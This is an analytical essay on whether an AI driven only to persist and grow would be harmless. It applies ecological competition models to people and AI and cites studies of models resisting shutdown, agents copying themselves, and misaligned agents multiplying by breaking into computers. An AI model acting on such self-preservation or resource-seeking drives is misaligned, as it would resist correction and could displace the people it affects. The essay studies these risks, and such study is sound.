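# Would an AI that seeks only to persist and grow be harmless?

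## What the question asks, and why some people answer yes

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to bring about some result. AI safety, the field that studies how such programs could cause harm, mostly deals with agents that have a job to do, such as running a factory or searching for a drug. The agent in this question aims only to keep existing and to become larger or more numerous. It has no job, takes no orders, and has no grudge against people or plans for them. Some people think such an AI would be harmless because it would have no reason to hurt anyone.

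Call its motive the growth drive. Persistence and growth are the AI's final goals, meaning that it wants them for their own sake, and it has no others. Most agents would want to survive for a different reason. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of a robot on its way to fetch coffee. The robot keeps clear of trucks when it crosses the street, because a smashed robot fetches no coffee. Coffee is the final goal. Staying in one piece is an instrumental goal, something the robot wants only because it helps with the coffee. Under the growth drive the order turns round, and the AI would fetch coffee only if doing so kept its power on. (Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources,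 tries to derive what the growth drive simply assumes.)

The question is a thought experiment. Nobody knows of a current AI system whose only goals are to persist and grow, and the evidence for even a milder tendency is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation, one of which tested 16 major models for resistance to shutdown in staged crises. The models acted to preserve themselves, but harmful action was the only way to protect the goal in those scenarios, so they may have been solving the problem they were given. Neither study tested whether models gather resources, which is the part of the growth drive that matters most here. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) surveys cases of agents resisting deactivation or trying to copy themselves to other machines, and attributes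 them to the pursuit of other goals rather than a survival instinct.

Something like the growth drive could still come about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions people who might deliberately give an AI a self-preservation goal, either because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity or because they want something more human-like to talk to. It could also happen by accident. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider an idealised agent that learns by collecting reward and can tamper with its own inputs. The agent sets its reward to the maximum and leaves it there, and from then on the only thing that can go wrong for it is a change to its code. Under the conditions they spell out, it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive.

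Freestone goes further in *There is only one goal or drive*, arguing that self-perpetuation is the only final goal anything has, since whatever fails at it disappears before it can achieve much else. This seems too strong as a claim about what agents want, since many people choose not to have children, but it is more plausible as a claim about which agents will survive.

### What grows, and how much

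An AI could grow by adding hardware, using more energy or running more copies of itself. In the short run, the number of copies can increase without much more hardware or energy, because storing a program takes very little of either and better code can fit more running copies onto the same machines. But every running copy needs a processor, and the processor needs electricity and cooling. An AI that cared only about the number of its running copies would therefore still eventually have a use for land, metal and power stations.

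The amount of growth the AI seeks matters more, and three cases need separate treatment: persistence only, growth up to a limit, and growth without limit.

For persistence only, Ring and Orseau supply an exact definition. Write c₀ for the agent's original code and c_t for its code at time t. The agent's score at that moment is

u_t = 1 if c_t = c₀, and u_t = 0 otherwise,

and the agent picks whichever action gives the highest expected total score over a fixed number of future steps. Nothing in the formula refers to people, territory or size. Such an agent can even be timid. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that it lives in such a world, it never tries that action again, and so it would never find out if the danger had passed.

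The formula also doesn't specify how the agent should survive, though. Ring and Orseau suggest that another agent, which has an ordinary goal but must first reach safety, might do so by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A survival agent would have the same options and would choose among them based only on its chances of survival.

*Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) argues that the usual fears of AI catastrophe rest on long chains of unlikely steps. Yet Özkural writes that nobody could trust a "survivalist AI", because it would see every other intelligent being as a potential threat and would dispense with humans once they used too much of what it needed. He then adds that, with abundant energy from a star and no obsession with true immortality, it would probably be "quite peaceful". These judgments are consistent if they concern different agents. One wants its expected lifespan to be as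 long as possible, so it always benefits from more energy or fewer rivals. The other counts some level of safety as enough. So an AI that only wants to persist may act like one that wants to grow if no level of safety is enough for it.

An AI might want to grow only up to a limit. For example, it might want a thousand data centres and, once it has them, want only to keep them. Özkural proposes a similar limit as a safety measure, giving the AI a fixed budget of space, time and energy, after which it would wait for a new command. Designers would impose that budget on an agent with some other purpose, whereas here the limit is part of what the AI wants. In either case, much depends on how high the limit is, since it could be a thousand data centres or half the Earth's surface.

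Unlimited growth has no such point. Özkural's nearest example is an AI that maximises energy production. It would pick the cheapest and easiest sources, and he imagines it turning the whole planet into a nuclear furnace and a fossil fuel dump, destroying the entire ecosystem.

### Resources, niches and carrying capacity

Living populations are the closest real things to an agent that only persists and grows. In ecology, a resource is anything that a population uses up or occupies, leaving less for others, such as food, water, light or nesting space. Populations rarely run short of everything at once. The limiting resource is the one whose shortage stops further growth, as nesting holes might for a bird with plenty to eat.

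An environment's carrying capacity, written K, is the population it can sustain without competitors. At that size, births and deaths balance. K depends on both the environment and the species, since a species that needs less food per head can reach a larger population on the same supply.

A niche is the set of resources and conditions that a species needs, together with its effects on them. Africa's two rhinoceros species have different niches, so they can share a plain without eating each other's food. The white rhinoceros has a broad mouth and crops grass, while the black rhinoceros has a pointed lip and picks leaves off thorny bushes.

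The same terms fit an AI reasonably well. Its resources would be electricity, chips, metals, land and something to carry away heat. K would be the number of copies, or the amount of hardware, that those supplies could keep running. Its niche would overlap with the human one in some places (power, land, fresh water for cooling) and hardly at all in others, since computers don't need food and people can't live in a vacuum. Much of the disagreement about the growth drive is about the size of that overlap.

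### No ill will, and no harm

The intuition that the AI would be harmless easily confuses wishing no harm with doing no harm. A driver who hits a pedestrian in fog does harm without wishing any. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the AIs in its scenarios cause disaster by trying to achieve their goals, without the malice of a fictional villain. Özkural stretches the word "malevolent" to cover anyone who takes resources that others need much more for their survival, or who is indifferent to another's suffering or death. That is an odd use of the word, but it correctly identifies how an AI without ill will could do harm.

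Whether the AI is harmless depends on what happens to people. In the mildest outcome, humans and the AI coexist, perhaps trading, perhaps with little contact. A worse outcome is marginalisation, in which people survive on whatever land and power the AI has no use for and no longer decide anything important about their own future. The human population could also collapse to a remnant or, worst of all, go extinct. An AI is benign, in the sense used here, if it leaves humans alive and able to run their own lives. Only coexistence meets that standard, because even people living comfortably on a reserve would fall short of it if they had no say in what happened outside.

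### The case for yes

People who answer yes can argue that much of the cruelty in human history came from motives particular to humans and related animals, such as fear of strangers, revenge, hunger for status, and the urge to make others obey. An AI that seeks only to persist and grow would have none of these motives and would gain nothing from anyone's suffering. Attacking people would use energy and endanger its own continuation, the one thing it values, because humans have nuclear weapons and can turn off its power. It would not eat, and it could settle in places that people cannot use. Trees also persist and grow, and people live among them without fear.

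Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has defended two parts of this argument. In the BCG interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, because they can work with them or compete against them, so superintelligent AIs would care mainly about each other. He adds that people do not kill off ants just because people are smarter. Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017) reports his prediction that AI will see little point in staying in "our bit of the biosphere" and will leave for where the resources are.

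The ant example is weaker than it looks. Ants as a group have fared well under human indifference, but nests on building sites have fared much worse. The argument from space is better because it gives the AI somewhere else to grow. But the AI would have to grow on Earth before it could leave, and it is hard to see why an AI that wanted unlimited growth would leave Earth's resources behind.

Rupam Mahmood (2016) makes a more social version of the argument in *Concerns About AI Safety*. He argues that humans could live with, and benefit from, AI systems whose purpose is to take care of themselves rather than to serve people. Bankers, cab drivers and bartenders are self-interested too, and their customers still benefit from them. He calls this a proof by example. He thinks fear of agents with other goals is an old animal response that has led humans to war and slavery, while trade and shared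 institutions have usually turned out better over the long run. He also argues, on practical grounds, that if a manufacturer makes a million robots, maintenance scales best when the robots do it themselves. And he finds the alternative incoherent, because an AI could not both have general superhuman abilities and be under substantial human control.

The proof by example shows that self-interest alone does not rule out coexistence. It is less clear how far this applies to an AI with a drive to grow. Cab drivers need passengers, answer to the police, have about the same powers as their passengers and cannot copy themselves. Mahmood acknowledges the gap in power and replies that humans have managed, with effort, to live alongside weaker animals without exterminating them, though this is true of only some animals. He also grants that any promise of certain safety is questionable, and claims only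 that a violent end is not the sole possible outcome.

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial and error), holds a related view. In *The future of AI*, he says that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both cases decentralised cooperation is better than central control based on fear. *Sutton warns of risk of centralized control of AI* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he likens calls to pause AI development to restrictions on speech and to tariffs. But he may not expect coexistence to last, since the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment* reports his suggestion that AI agents might eventually assert their place as humanity's "successors". Sutton welcomes that future, but it need not be benign in the sense above.

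*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, makes the argument that draws most directly on biology. It disputes the idea that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one. It argues that species depend on one another rather than forming a hierarchy with a winner at the top, and that natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between them.

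Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, has since built on this. In an interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, he describes how simpler living things join to make more complex ones, as cells did in the first animals and as bees do in a hive. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports his view that cooperation is the key to growing complexity. He may well be right about how complexity arises, but this explains little about what happens to the lineages left out. Lineages that do join can also lose their independence. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from free-living bacteria and are now very numerous, but they can no longer live outside a cell.

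Richards and colleagues say that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, by hunting and over-consuming it, or by altering the climate or the other species' niche until that species can no longer live there. They hold that none of these applies to AI "as it stands". AI does not compete with people for resources, because it depends on them for energy, raw materials, chips, networks and maintenance, a dependence that the researchers expect to favour cooperation. It cannot physically hunt anyone. It could kill many people if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments would have to build such systems first, which would give people a chance to object. Richards and colleagues also judged AI's emissions in 2023 to be minuscule even compared with those of computing as a whole, and people control any expansion because they build the data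 centres.

One of their own examples is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth without malice is safe. To show that intelligence does not decide who survives, they point to the Late Devonian, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The example supports their point about intelligence, but the plants contributed to the extinction just by persisting and spreading, without meaning any harm.

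Their conclusion is also narrower than the claim that an AI with the growth drive would be harmless. It concerns only extinction, so an AI that marginalized people but left them alive would not contradict it. The words "as it stands" limit it further. Richards and colleagues accept that if mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and construction were all fully automated, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were a drain on resources. They think this unlikely for the foreseeable future. But an AI that wanted to grow would have strong reason to bring about that automation, and once it could supply itself, it and people would draw on some of the same supplies.

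## What competition models predict when two populations share resources

For about a century, ecologists have modelled populations that share resources. Even in the simplest models, where the members of each population only feed and multiply, one population can eliminate the other. Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka published the basic equations in the 1920s and early 1930s, and the biologist Georgy Gause soon tested them in the laboratory.

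The equations aren't limited to living things. *Species competition* (Hernández-García, López and colleagues, 2009) gives rival technologies in a market as another example of things that grow by consuming the same finite resources. Applying the equations to data centres is therefore reasonable, though the results can be no more reliable than the assumptions.

### From one population to two

A small population with plenty of resources grows in proportion to its size. Growth slows as the population approaches its carrying capacity K, and stops when it gets there. The logistic equation describes this:

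dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of the population and r is its growth rate per head when the population is small. At half its carrying capacity, a population grows at half that rate per head. Macmillan's textbook page *The theory of competition is an extension of logistic growth models* explains the bracketed term as competition between members of the same population.

A second population adds to the crowding. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations count its members too, after converting them into members of the first:

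dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

The competition coefficient α₁₂ converts members of species 2 into an equivalent number of members of species 1. If it is 0.4, ten members of species 2 slow the growth of species 1 as much as four more members of species 1 would. The coefficient α₂₁ converts in the other direction, and the two need not be equal. A horse eats as much grass as many rabbits do, so each horse limits the rabbit population far more than each rabbit limits the horse population.

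To find out who survives, let species 2 live alone until it reaches K₂, and then add a few members of species 1. Since N₁ is close to zero, each newcomer's growth rate is

r₁(1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁)

This is positive only if K₁ > α₁₂K₂. Species 1 can establish itself if the habitat can support more of its members than it would take to match the crowding caused by a full population of species 2. By the same argument, species 2 can invade a full population of species 1 only if K₂ > α₂₁K₁. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four outcomes.

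| Can species 1 invade? (K₁ > α₁₂K₂) | Can species 2 invade? (K₂ > α₂₁K₁) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| Yes | No | Species 1 survives alone |
| No | Yes | Species 2 survives alone |
| No | No | Whichever is well established keeps the other out |

*The logistic equation and a critique of the theory of natural selection* (2007) puts the requirement for lasting coexistence another way: competition within each species must be more intense than competition between them, so that each population limits its own growth more than it limits the other's.

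The growth rates r₁ and r₂ appear in neither condition, which may be surprising because people often worry first about how fast software can copy itself. An AI that copied itself ten times faster would reach its limit sooner, but whether the other population survived would depend on the carrying capacities and the competition coefficients. Speed does matter in the last row of the table, where a fast grower may establish itself first. It would also matter to people who wanted time to react, but the equations don't include human reactions.

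### People and an AI in the same equations

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let species 1 be people and species 2 the running copies of an AI with the growth drive. Let K₁ = 100 and K₂ = 200, in arbitrary units, and α₂₁ = 0.3.

Suppose first that α₁₂ = 0.8. A full population of AI copies then limits human growth as much as 160 units of people would, in a habitat that can carry 100, so people eventually die out. The AI can expand even when the human population is full, because those people take up only 30 of the AI's 200 units of capacity. If r₁ is 2% a year, the last people decline by about 1.2% a year once the AI has reached its limit. Their number then halves roughly every 58 years, through fewer births or earlier deaths.

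Now suppose that α₁₂ = 0.4. The burden falls to 80, both invasion conditions hold, and neither population disappears. Setting both brackets to zero gives the sizes at which they settle:

N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = 20/0.88 ≈ 23

N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = 170/0.88 ≈ 193

An ecologist would call this stable coexistence, even though the human population has lost 77% of what it could have had and the AI about 3%. In ecology, "coexistence" means only that both populations persist, which is a much weaker standard than being benign.

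The result is also fragile. With α₁₂ still at 0.4, people die out once K₂ reaches 250, a rise of only a quarter. More generally, they survive only while

α₁₂ < K₁/K₂

With K₁ at 100, α₁₂ must stay below 0.005 if K₂ is 20,000, and below 0.00005 if K₂ is 2 million. If the AI's carrying capacity, K₂, rises without limit, α₁₂ must fall at least in proportion, or people disappear.

Whether the human population would fall depends on where the AI's growth comes from. Suppose better code halves the power each copy needs. The same power station then runs twice as many copies, each of which takes half as much from people, so K₂ doubles, α₁₂ halves and people are no worse off. Much the same is true if the AI builds solar panels in orbit, which raise K₂ without using anything on the ground. But if it puts the panels on farmland, K₂ rises while α₁₂ stays roughly the same. The product α₁₂K₂, the total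 burden on people, is therefore a better guide to the danger than the number of copies. An AI that wanted unlimited growth would presumably use all of these methods, since even a more efficient AI could run more copies with the farmland than without it.

An AI that wants to grow only up to a limit leaves more resources for people. If it stops at a size T below what it could reach, the human population settles at K₁ − α₁₂T. With K₁ = 100 and α₁₂ = 0.4, the human population settles at 60 if the AI stops at 100, and at 96 if it stops at 10. Even with α₁₂ = 0.8, where unlimited growth would eliminate people, an AI that stopped at 100 would leave a human population of 20.

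### Who can live on the least

The Lotka–Volterra equations summarise competition in two coefficients and do not include what the populations consume. The American ecologist David Tilman developed a theory that tracks the resource itself. LibreTexts' *Resource competition* points out that the competitors in such a theory need never come into contact. They affect each other only by using up something both need, so the theory suits the question of an AI with no ill will.

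Suppose that a population's birth rate rises with the amount of resource R left in the environment, quickly at first and then levelling off. Its growth rate per head is

μmax R/(k + R) − m

where μmax is the birth rate when the resource is unlimited, m is the rate at which members die or otherwise drop out, and k, the half-saturation constant, is the resource level at which births run at half their maximum. A small k means that the population does well on thin supplies. The population holds steady when births equal losses:

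μmax R = m(k + R)

R(μmax − m) = mk

R* = mk/(μmax − m)

The population grows when the resource is above R*, drawing the resource down, and shrinks when the resource is below R*. Left alone, it ends up holding the resource at exactly R*. A second population with a lower R* can still grow at that level, and its growth pushes the resource too low for the first population to survive. *Tilman Resource Competition Model*, the documentation of a computer program, gives the same formula and the rule that follows from it: with one resource, the population with the lowest R* wins.

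The rule is unusually easy to test because researchers can measure each species' R* before the competitors meet. LibreTexts suggests growing plants in pots with different amounts of fertiliser and noting the level at which they just survive. *Competition between phytoplankton and bacteria* (2012) states the rule as a theorem for microbes in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients and a steady outflow. It also mentions a lake in which the species with the lowest requirement for phosphate or silicate won.

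Consider two invented consumers, A and B.

| | μmax | k | m | Growth per head with unlimited resource | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |

While the resource is abundant, A grows faster than B, and it continues to do so until the resource level falls to about 18. At 10, A stops growing, but B still grows at 0.1 per head and keeps eating. By the time the level reaches 4, A is shrinking by about 0.21 per head. It eventually dies out, even though B does nothing to it except eat the resource they share.

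A textbook chapter called *Competition* rearranges the formula to help explain this. Dividing top and bottom by m gives R* = k/(μmax/m − 1), where μmax/m is the number of offspring a member would have in its lifetime if resources were unlimited. A would have 2 and B only 1.5, but B needs only a fifth as much resource as A to breed at half its maximum rate, and this outweighs A's advantage.

Either people or an AI could have the lower R* for a shared resource such as electricity. They probably differ most in their loss rate, m. A person without food dies within weeks, while a program without power can sit in storage and start again later. Its chips still age, but its m could be close to zero, and R* approaches zero as m does. Such an AI could outlast people on a very small supply even if it spread slowly.

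### Why lakes hold more than one species

If the species with the lowest R* always won, the world should contain far fewer species than it does. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) considered phytoplankton, the microscopic plant-like organisms that drift in lakes and seas. Many species live together in well-mixed water, even though they need much the same materials and the principle of competitive exclusion predicts that one species should take over. Competition should also be severe, because natural waters are short of nutrients, at least in summer. Hutchinson noted that the principle follows mathematically from a few simple postulates, so at least one of them must be wrong in any real case that contradicts it. He mainly suspected the assumption that conditions stay constant long enough for competition to finish.

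This is good evidence for people who expect coexistence with an AI. The models that predict exclusion leave out something that protects species in nature, and ecologists have since identified several things it could be.

Peter Chesson's version of the theory separates two things that decide whether a pair of species can live together. One is niche overlap, written ρ, and the other is the fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂, which compares the two as competitors. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, set out the condition:

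ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

In terms of the carrying capacities and competition coefficients,

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁)

κ₁/κ₂ = (K₁/K₂)√(α₂₁/α₁₂)

With complete overlap, ρ = 1 and the species must be exactly equal, which hardly ever happens. As the overlap shrinks, the permitted range widens, and at zero overlap even a hopeless competitor survives. This is the best theoretical case for coexistence with a much more capable AI, since a large enough difference in niches can make up for almost any inequality. (The word "fitness" invites misunderstanding, as *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) warns. It does not measure health or merit.)

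The earlier example gives the same answers as before. With α₁₂ = 0.4, the overlap is 0.35 and the fitness ratio is 0.43, which lies between 0.35 and 2.89, so people persist. With α₁₂ = 0.8, the overlap rises to 0.49 and the ratio falls to 0.31, which is too low for people to persist. If K₂ then grows while the coefficients stay the same, the overlap stays constant but the ratio keeps falling, so for any fixed overlap, people cannot survive a large enough AI.

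Doubling α₁₂ changed both the overlap and the fitness ratio. Song and colleagues use models that include the resources to show that the two almost always change together, and that a change meant to help coexistence through one can harm it through the other. They recommend treating both as summaries of what competition does, not as its causes. They also doubt that the condition has any simple equivalent for more than two species. This limits its use here, because people depend on crops, livestock and soil organisms, which an AI could also displace.

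#### More than one resource

A second protection comes from having several resources. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (Wang and Liu, 2019) reviews the classical proof that, at steady population sizes, the number of consumer species cannot exceed the number of resources. With one resource, each species needs a particular level of it for births to match deaths, so two species can both hold steady only if they happen to need exactly the same level. With two resources, there are two levels that can adjust, so two species can hold steady together, but a third could join them only by another coincidence.

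Wang and Liu then get around the limit by modeling hunting explicitly and letting two members of the same species chase the same prey. In their simulations, two consumer species persist on a single type of prey even though one has a death rate 8% higher than the other's. This is probably because members of a common species more often chase the same animal and interfere with each other.

Two species can share two resources only if each is the better competitor for one of them and, roughly speaking, each uses more of the one that limits it most. Even an AI that does not eat might not meet these conditions with people. *Tilman Resource Competition Model* describes a version of the theory in which each species grows only as fast as its scarcest resource allows. People need land, water and energy to produce food, and if an AI pushed any one of these below the level they require, they would die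 out.

#### Changing conditions

The third protection, as Hutchinson suspected, is an environment that changes over time. In *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models*, Burkart, Willeke and Frey (2022) study two species competing for a resource that switches regularly between abundant and scarce. The gleaner, like B above, can survive on less of the resource, while the opportunist, like A, grows faster when it is abundant.

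In constant conditions, the gleaner wins. It also wins when lean periods are short, because its numbers barely drop. When lean periods are long, both populations crash, but the opportunist recovers faster each time the resource returns and eventually drives out the gleaner, reversing the R* rule. If lean periods are longer still, both species die out. At lengths between those that favor the gleaner and those that favor the opportunist, the two effects balance and both species persist.

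Changing conditions can let two populations coexist when the conditions change about as fast as the populations grow. When conditions change much faster, an averaged form of the R* rule still predicts a single winner. When they change much more slowly, one population excludes the other before conditions change.

Such fluctuations probably wouldn't help people much. They protect a species that does better than its rival at some point in the cycle, but a species that grew more slowly in good times and needed more in bad times would lose in every phase. People may have an advantage when the power fails, since they can live for a time without electricity, but an AI in storage could wait out the outage. And if the AI could displace people within a few years, changes that took decades would come too late to help them.

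### Competition without fighting

The mathematicians Garvey and Fowler (2024) argue in *The Principle of Competitive Survival* that the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of competition, describe aggression, because one population actively removes the other. True competition, in their view, is passive: "the competitors might starve, but they do not fight." If they are right, the equations describe the sort of AI that the growth drive rules out.

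Their own model lets populations affect each other only by using up resources. Each population follows a logistic equation, but its carrying capacity now depends on what is left to eat. With a single resource R, it is

dNᵢ/dt = rᵢNᵢ(1 − Nᵢ/Kᵢ), with Kᵢ = gᵢR

where gᵢ is the number of members that one unit of the resource can support. The resource renews itself and loses what the populations consume. Garvey and Fowler prove that the state in which every population survives is always stable, for any number of populations and resources. On this account an AI that merely consumed could never drive anyone extinct.

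The proof is sound, but the first equation already determines the result, because in it Garvey and Fowler in effect assume that no rare population ever starves to death. When a population is very small, Nᵢ/Kᵢ is close to zero and the population grows at nearly its full rate rᵢ, however little food remains, provided there is some. In the R* theory, by contrast, members of a small population die faster than they breed when the resource falls below R*. Real animals behave more like that, since the last members of a starving herd don't multiply at full speed.

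A population can also survive in their model while losing nearly all its members. Suppose a resource has a maximum level of 100 and a maximum supply rate of 100, every member of either population consumes it with a coefficient of 0.01, and g₁ = 1. Population 1 settles at about 62 when it is alone. If a second population produces 99 times as many members from each unit of the resource, population 1 falls to 9.5. If the second population produces 9,999 times as many, population 1 falls to about 1. This still counts as stable coexistence because population 1 never reaches zero.

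Their interpretation of the older equations is also hard to accept. The R* theory predicts extinction even though neither population attacks the other. Garvey and Fowler note that some models based purely on feeding reduce to the classical equations if the resource settles quickly. So the classical equations can describe populations that only eat as well as populations that fight, and the coefficients alone are not enough to tell which.

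### Chance

All of these equations treat populations as continuous quantities, but real populations consist of individuals, and a small population can die out by chance. *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion* (2019) examines pairs of species that could coexist according to the equations, and calculates the average time until one dies out by chance.

Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated the individuals directly. They search nearby cells of a 50-by-50 grid for food, which grows back. Each dies if it can't get three units of food per generation. The two species differ only in how readily they breed. When the other conditions for reproduction are met, a member of the slow species has a 1 in 80 chance of reproducing, and a member of the fast species has a 1 in 10 or 1 in 15 chance, depending on the experiment.

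In constant conditions, ten fast breeders introduced among 100 slow ones eliminated the slow breeders in every run. This took 654 generations on average with the faster of two types of invader and 1,223 with the other. When everything else is equal, a higher birth rate lowers R*, so the faster breeder should win. This is consistent with the slower grower's win in the case of A and B, because A and B also differed in their needs.

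Winters made the outcome much less certain. In one set-up, each season lasted 30 generations and food grew back 21 times more slowly in winter. Stevenson ran it ten times, changing only the random numbers. In one run the fast breeders died out in the first winter. In others they lasted 20,000 or 180,000 generations. In another run the slow breeders died out after 150,000 generations, having recovered several times from a single individual, first around generation 50,000. In another set-up, with a different kind of winter, both species were still present after a million generations.

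In one simulated case, competitors also helped each other. One fast-breeding species always died out eventually when it lived alone under that second kind of winter, because it crowded its habitat and stored too little food. It lasted longer when slow breeders occupied some of the space.

Competition between people and an AI would run only once, and even a correct model might only give the odds of each outcome. Near the boundary between coexistence and exclusion, those odds could be spread widely across the outcomes. Chance matters less far from the boundary, as the constant environment showed.

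### Models of AI populations, and what they leave out

A few researchers have begun to apply population ecology to AI itself. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when a group of misaligned AI agents (agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend) could keep multiplying by breaking into computers and starting more agents there. Their equation for agents that work together is

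τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

N is the number of active agents, and τ is the average length of an attempt to add more. A joint attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new agents for each existing one. During each attempt, a fraction μ of the existing agents drops out because defenders find them or their computing budgets run out. If κ were 2 and μ were 0.1, the population would grow only when the chance of success was above 5%.

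If the agents worked alone, that chance would depend on individual ability and would be the same for ten agents as for ten thousand. When they collaborate, it rises with their number. There can then be a critical size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows, even though no single agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect. It resembles the last row of the table of outcomes, where a newcomer fails if it starts small but succeeds if it starts large. Tests on a handful of agents may therefore make larger groups seem safer than they are, so Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments.

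Their basic model assumes that computing power never becomes scarce, and it includes no competitor. It therefore describes how an AI population might get started, while the competition equations describe what happens once supplies run short. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *npj Complexity*) takes a broader approach and derives three indicators of risk from ecological models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators have the same gaps as the models they come from, and some of those gaps are large for an intelligent competitor.

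Most obviously, these models leave out foresight. Stevenson's fast breeders could not survive their first winter if 100 of them started together, because they ate everything and saved too little. An AI could foresee such a shortage and might hold back for a while, but only as far as this helped it to persist and grow later, so its restraint would protect people only by coincidence. People have foresight too, and could cut off an AI's power long before it approached any carrying capacity.

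Affili (2021), in *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics*, changes the Lotka–Volterra equations so that one population can attack the other and choose how aggressive to be as events unfold, while the defender makes no choices. Only one population survives. For some starting sizes no strategy lets the attacker win, and for others it wins only by switching between extreme levels of aggression.

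The equations leave out bargaining, so two populations can't agree on a border, pay each other for electricity or threaten to destroy something both need. Either side might prefer a smaller but secure share to a damaging contest, which could produce coexistence where the equations predict exclusion. A bargain could also go badly for a side with little to offer.

The models also leave out invention, because K and α are constants the modeller sets at the start. People have raised their own carrying capacity many times, for example with irrigation and artificial fertiliser. An AI might find energy sources that reduce its demands on people, or it might learn to use something that only people had used before, such as crops, which it could burn for power. In the example with α₁₂ = 0.4, an invention that raised the coefficient to just over 0.5 would turn coexistence into extinction.

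## What happened when real species competed

Many species have competed for the same food or space in laboratories, forests and orchards, so we can check the predictions of the competition equations. But it is hard to tell whether competition alone eliminated the losing species. A newcomer that eats the same food as a native species may also infect it or eat its young, and it often arrives while people are cutting down the forest where the native species lives.

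### Laboratory cultures

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these complications. In *The Struggle for Existence*, Gause (1934) describes growing *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, in small tubes with a controlled supply of food. When a species lived alone, its population rose and then levelled off, as the logistic equation predicts. *P. caudatum* died out within weeks when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*.

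*P. caudatum* survived when it was grown with a different species, *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure based on these experiments, attributes the difference to diet. *P. aurelia* ate mostly the same suspended bacteria as *P. caudatum*, whereas *P. bursaria* lived largely on yeast. This fits the theory that species with less niche overlap can live together. Even so, *P. caudatum* and *P. bursaria* were each less numerous together than they would have been alone.

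Even between the two bacteria-eaters, the result depended on conditions. In *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, which gave it the advantage if success depended on using food quickly. *P. aurelia* had the advantage if success depended on surviving the waste that built up in the water, which it tolerated better.

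Thomas Park, at the University of Chicago, ran much longer experiments with two species of flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum* and *T. confusum*, which spend their whole lives in flour. In work published in 1954, he kept mixed cultures in six climates and waited until only one species was left in each.

| Climate | *T. castaneum* won | *T. confusum* won |
|---|---|---|
| 34°C, moist | 100% | 0% |
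| 34°C, dry | 10% | 90% |
| 29°C, moist | 86% | 14% |
| 29°C, dry | 13% | 87% |
| 24°C, moist | 31% | 69% |
| 24°C, dry | 0% | 100% |

One species always eliminated the other, but neither was the better competitor everywhere. In the four climates between the extremes, cultures set up the same way ended differently, so Park could give only the odds. A parasite changed those odds. In his earlier experiments, *T. confusum* won 66 of 74 cultures with the parasite, while *T. castaneum* won 12 of the 18 without it.

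Park's beetles are limited evidence about pure competition, because both species eat eggs and pupae, including each other's. Exclusion may not be inevitable, either. *Park's Tribolium Competition Experiments* (2003) describes a mathematical model in which either species can exclude the other, but both can also persist in a repeating cycle. Standard theory rules out such coexistence between two nearly identical species on one resource. The coexistence is only a prediction, though, and Park's own cultures nearly always ended with a single species.

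So competition can eliminate a population, and in Gause's tubes it did so without any fighting. But the losing species had nowhere else to live in a tube or a jar of flour, whereas it usually would in a natural habitat.

### Squirrels

Landowners began releasing North American grey squirrels in Britain in the 1870s. Greys now outnumber the native red squirrels by roughly nine to one, and reds have disappeared from most of England and Wales. Greys live at higher densities in broadleaved woods, digest acorns better and take seeds that reds have buried. Where the two share a wood, female reds tend to be lighter and to breed less, and fewer young reds settle there.

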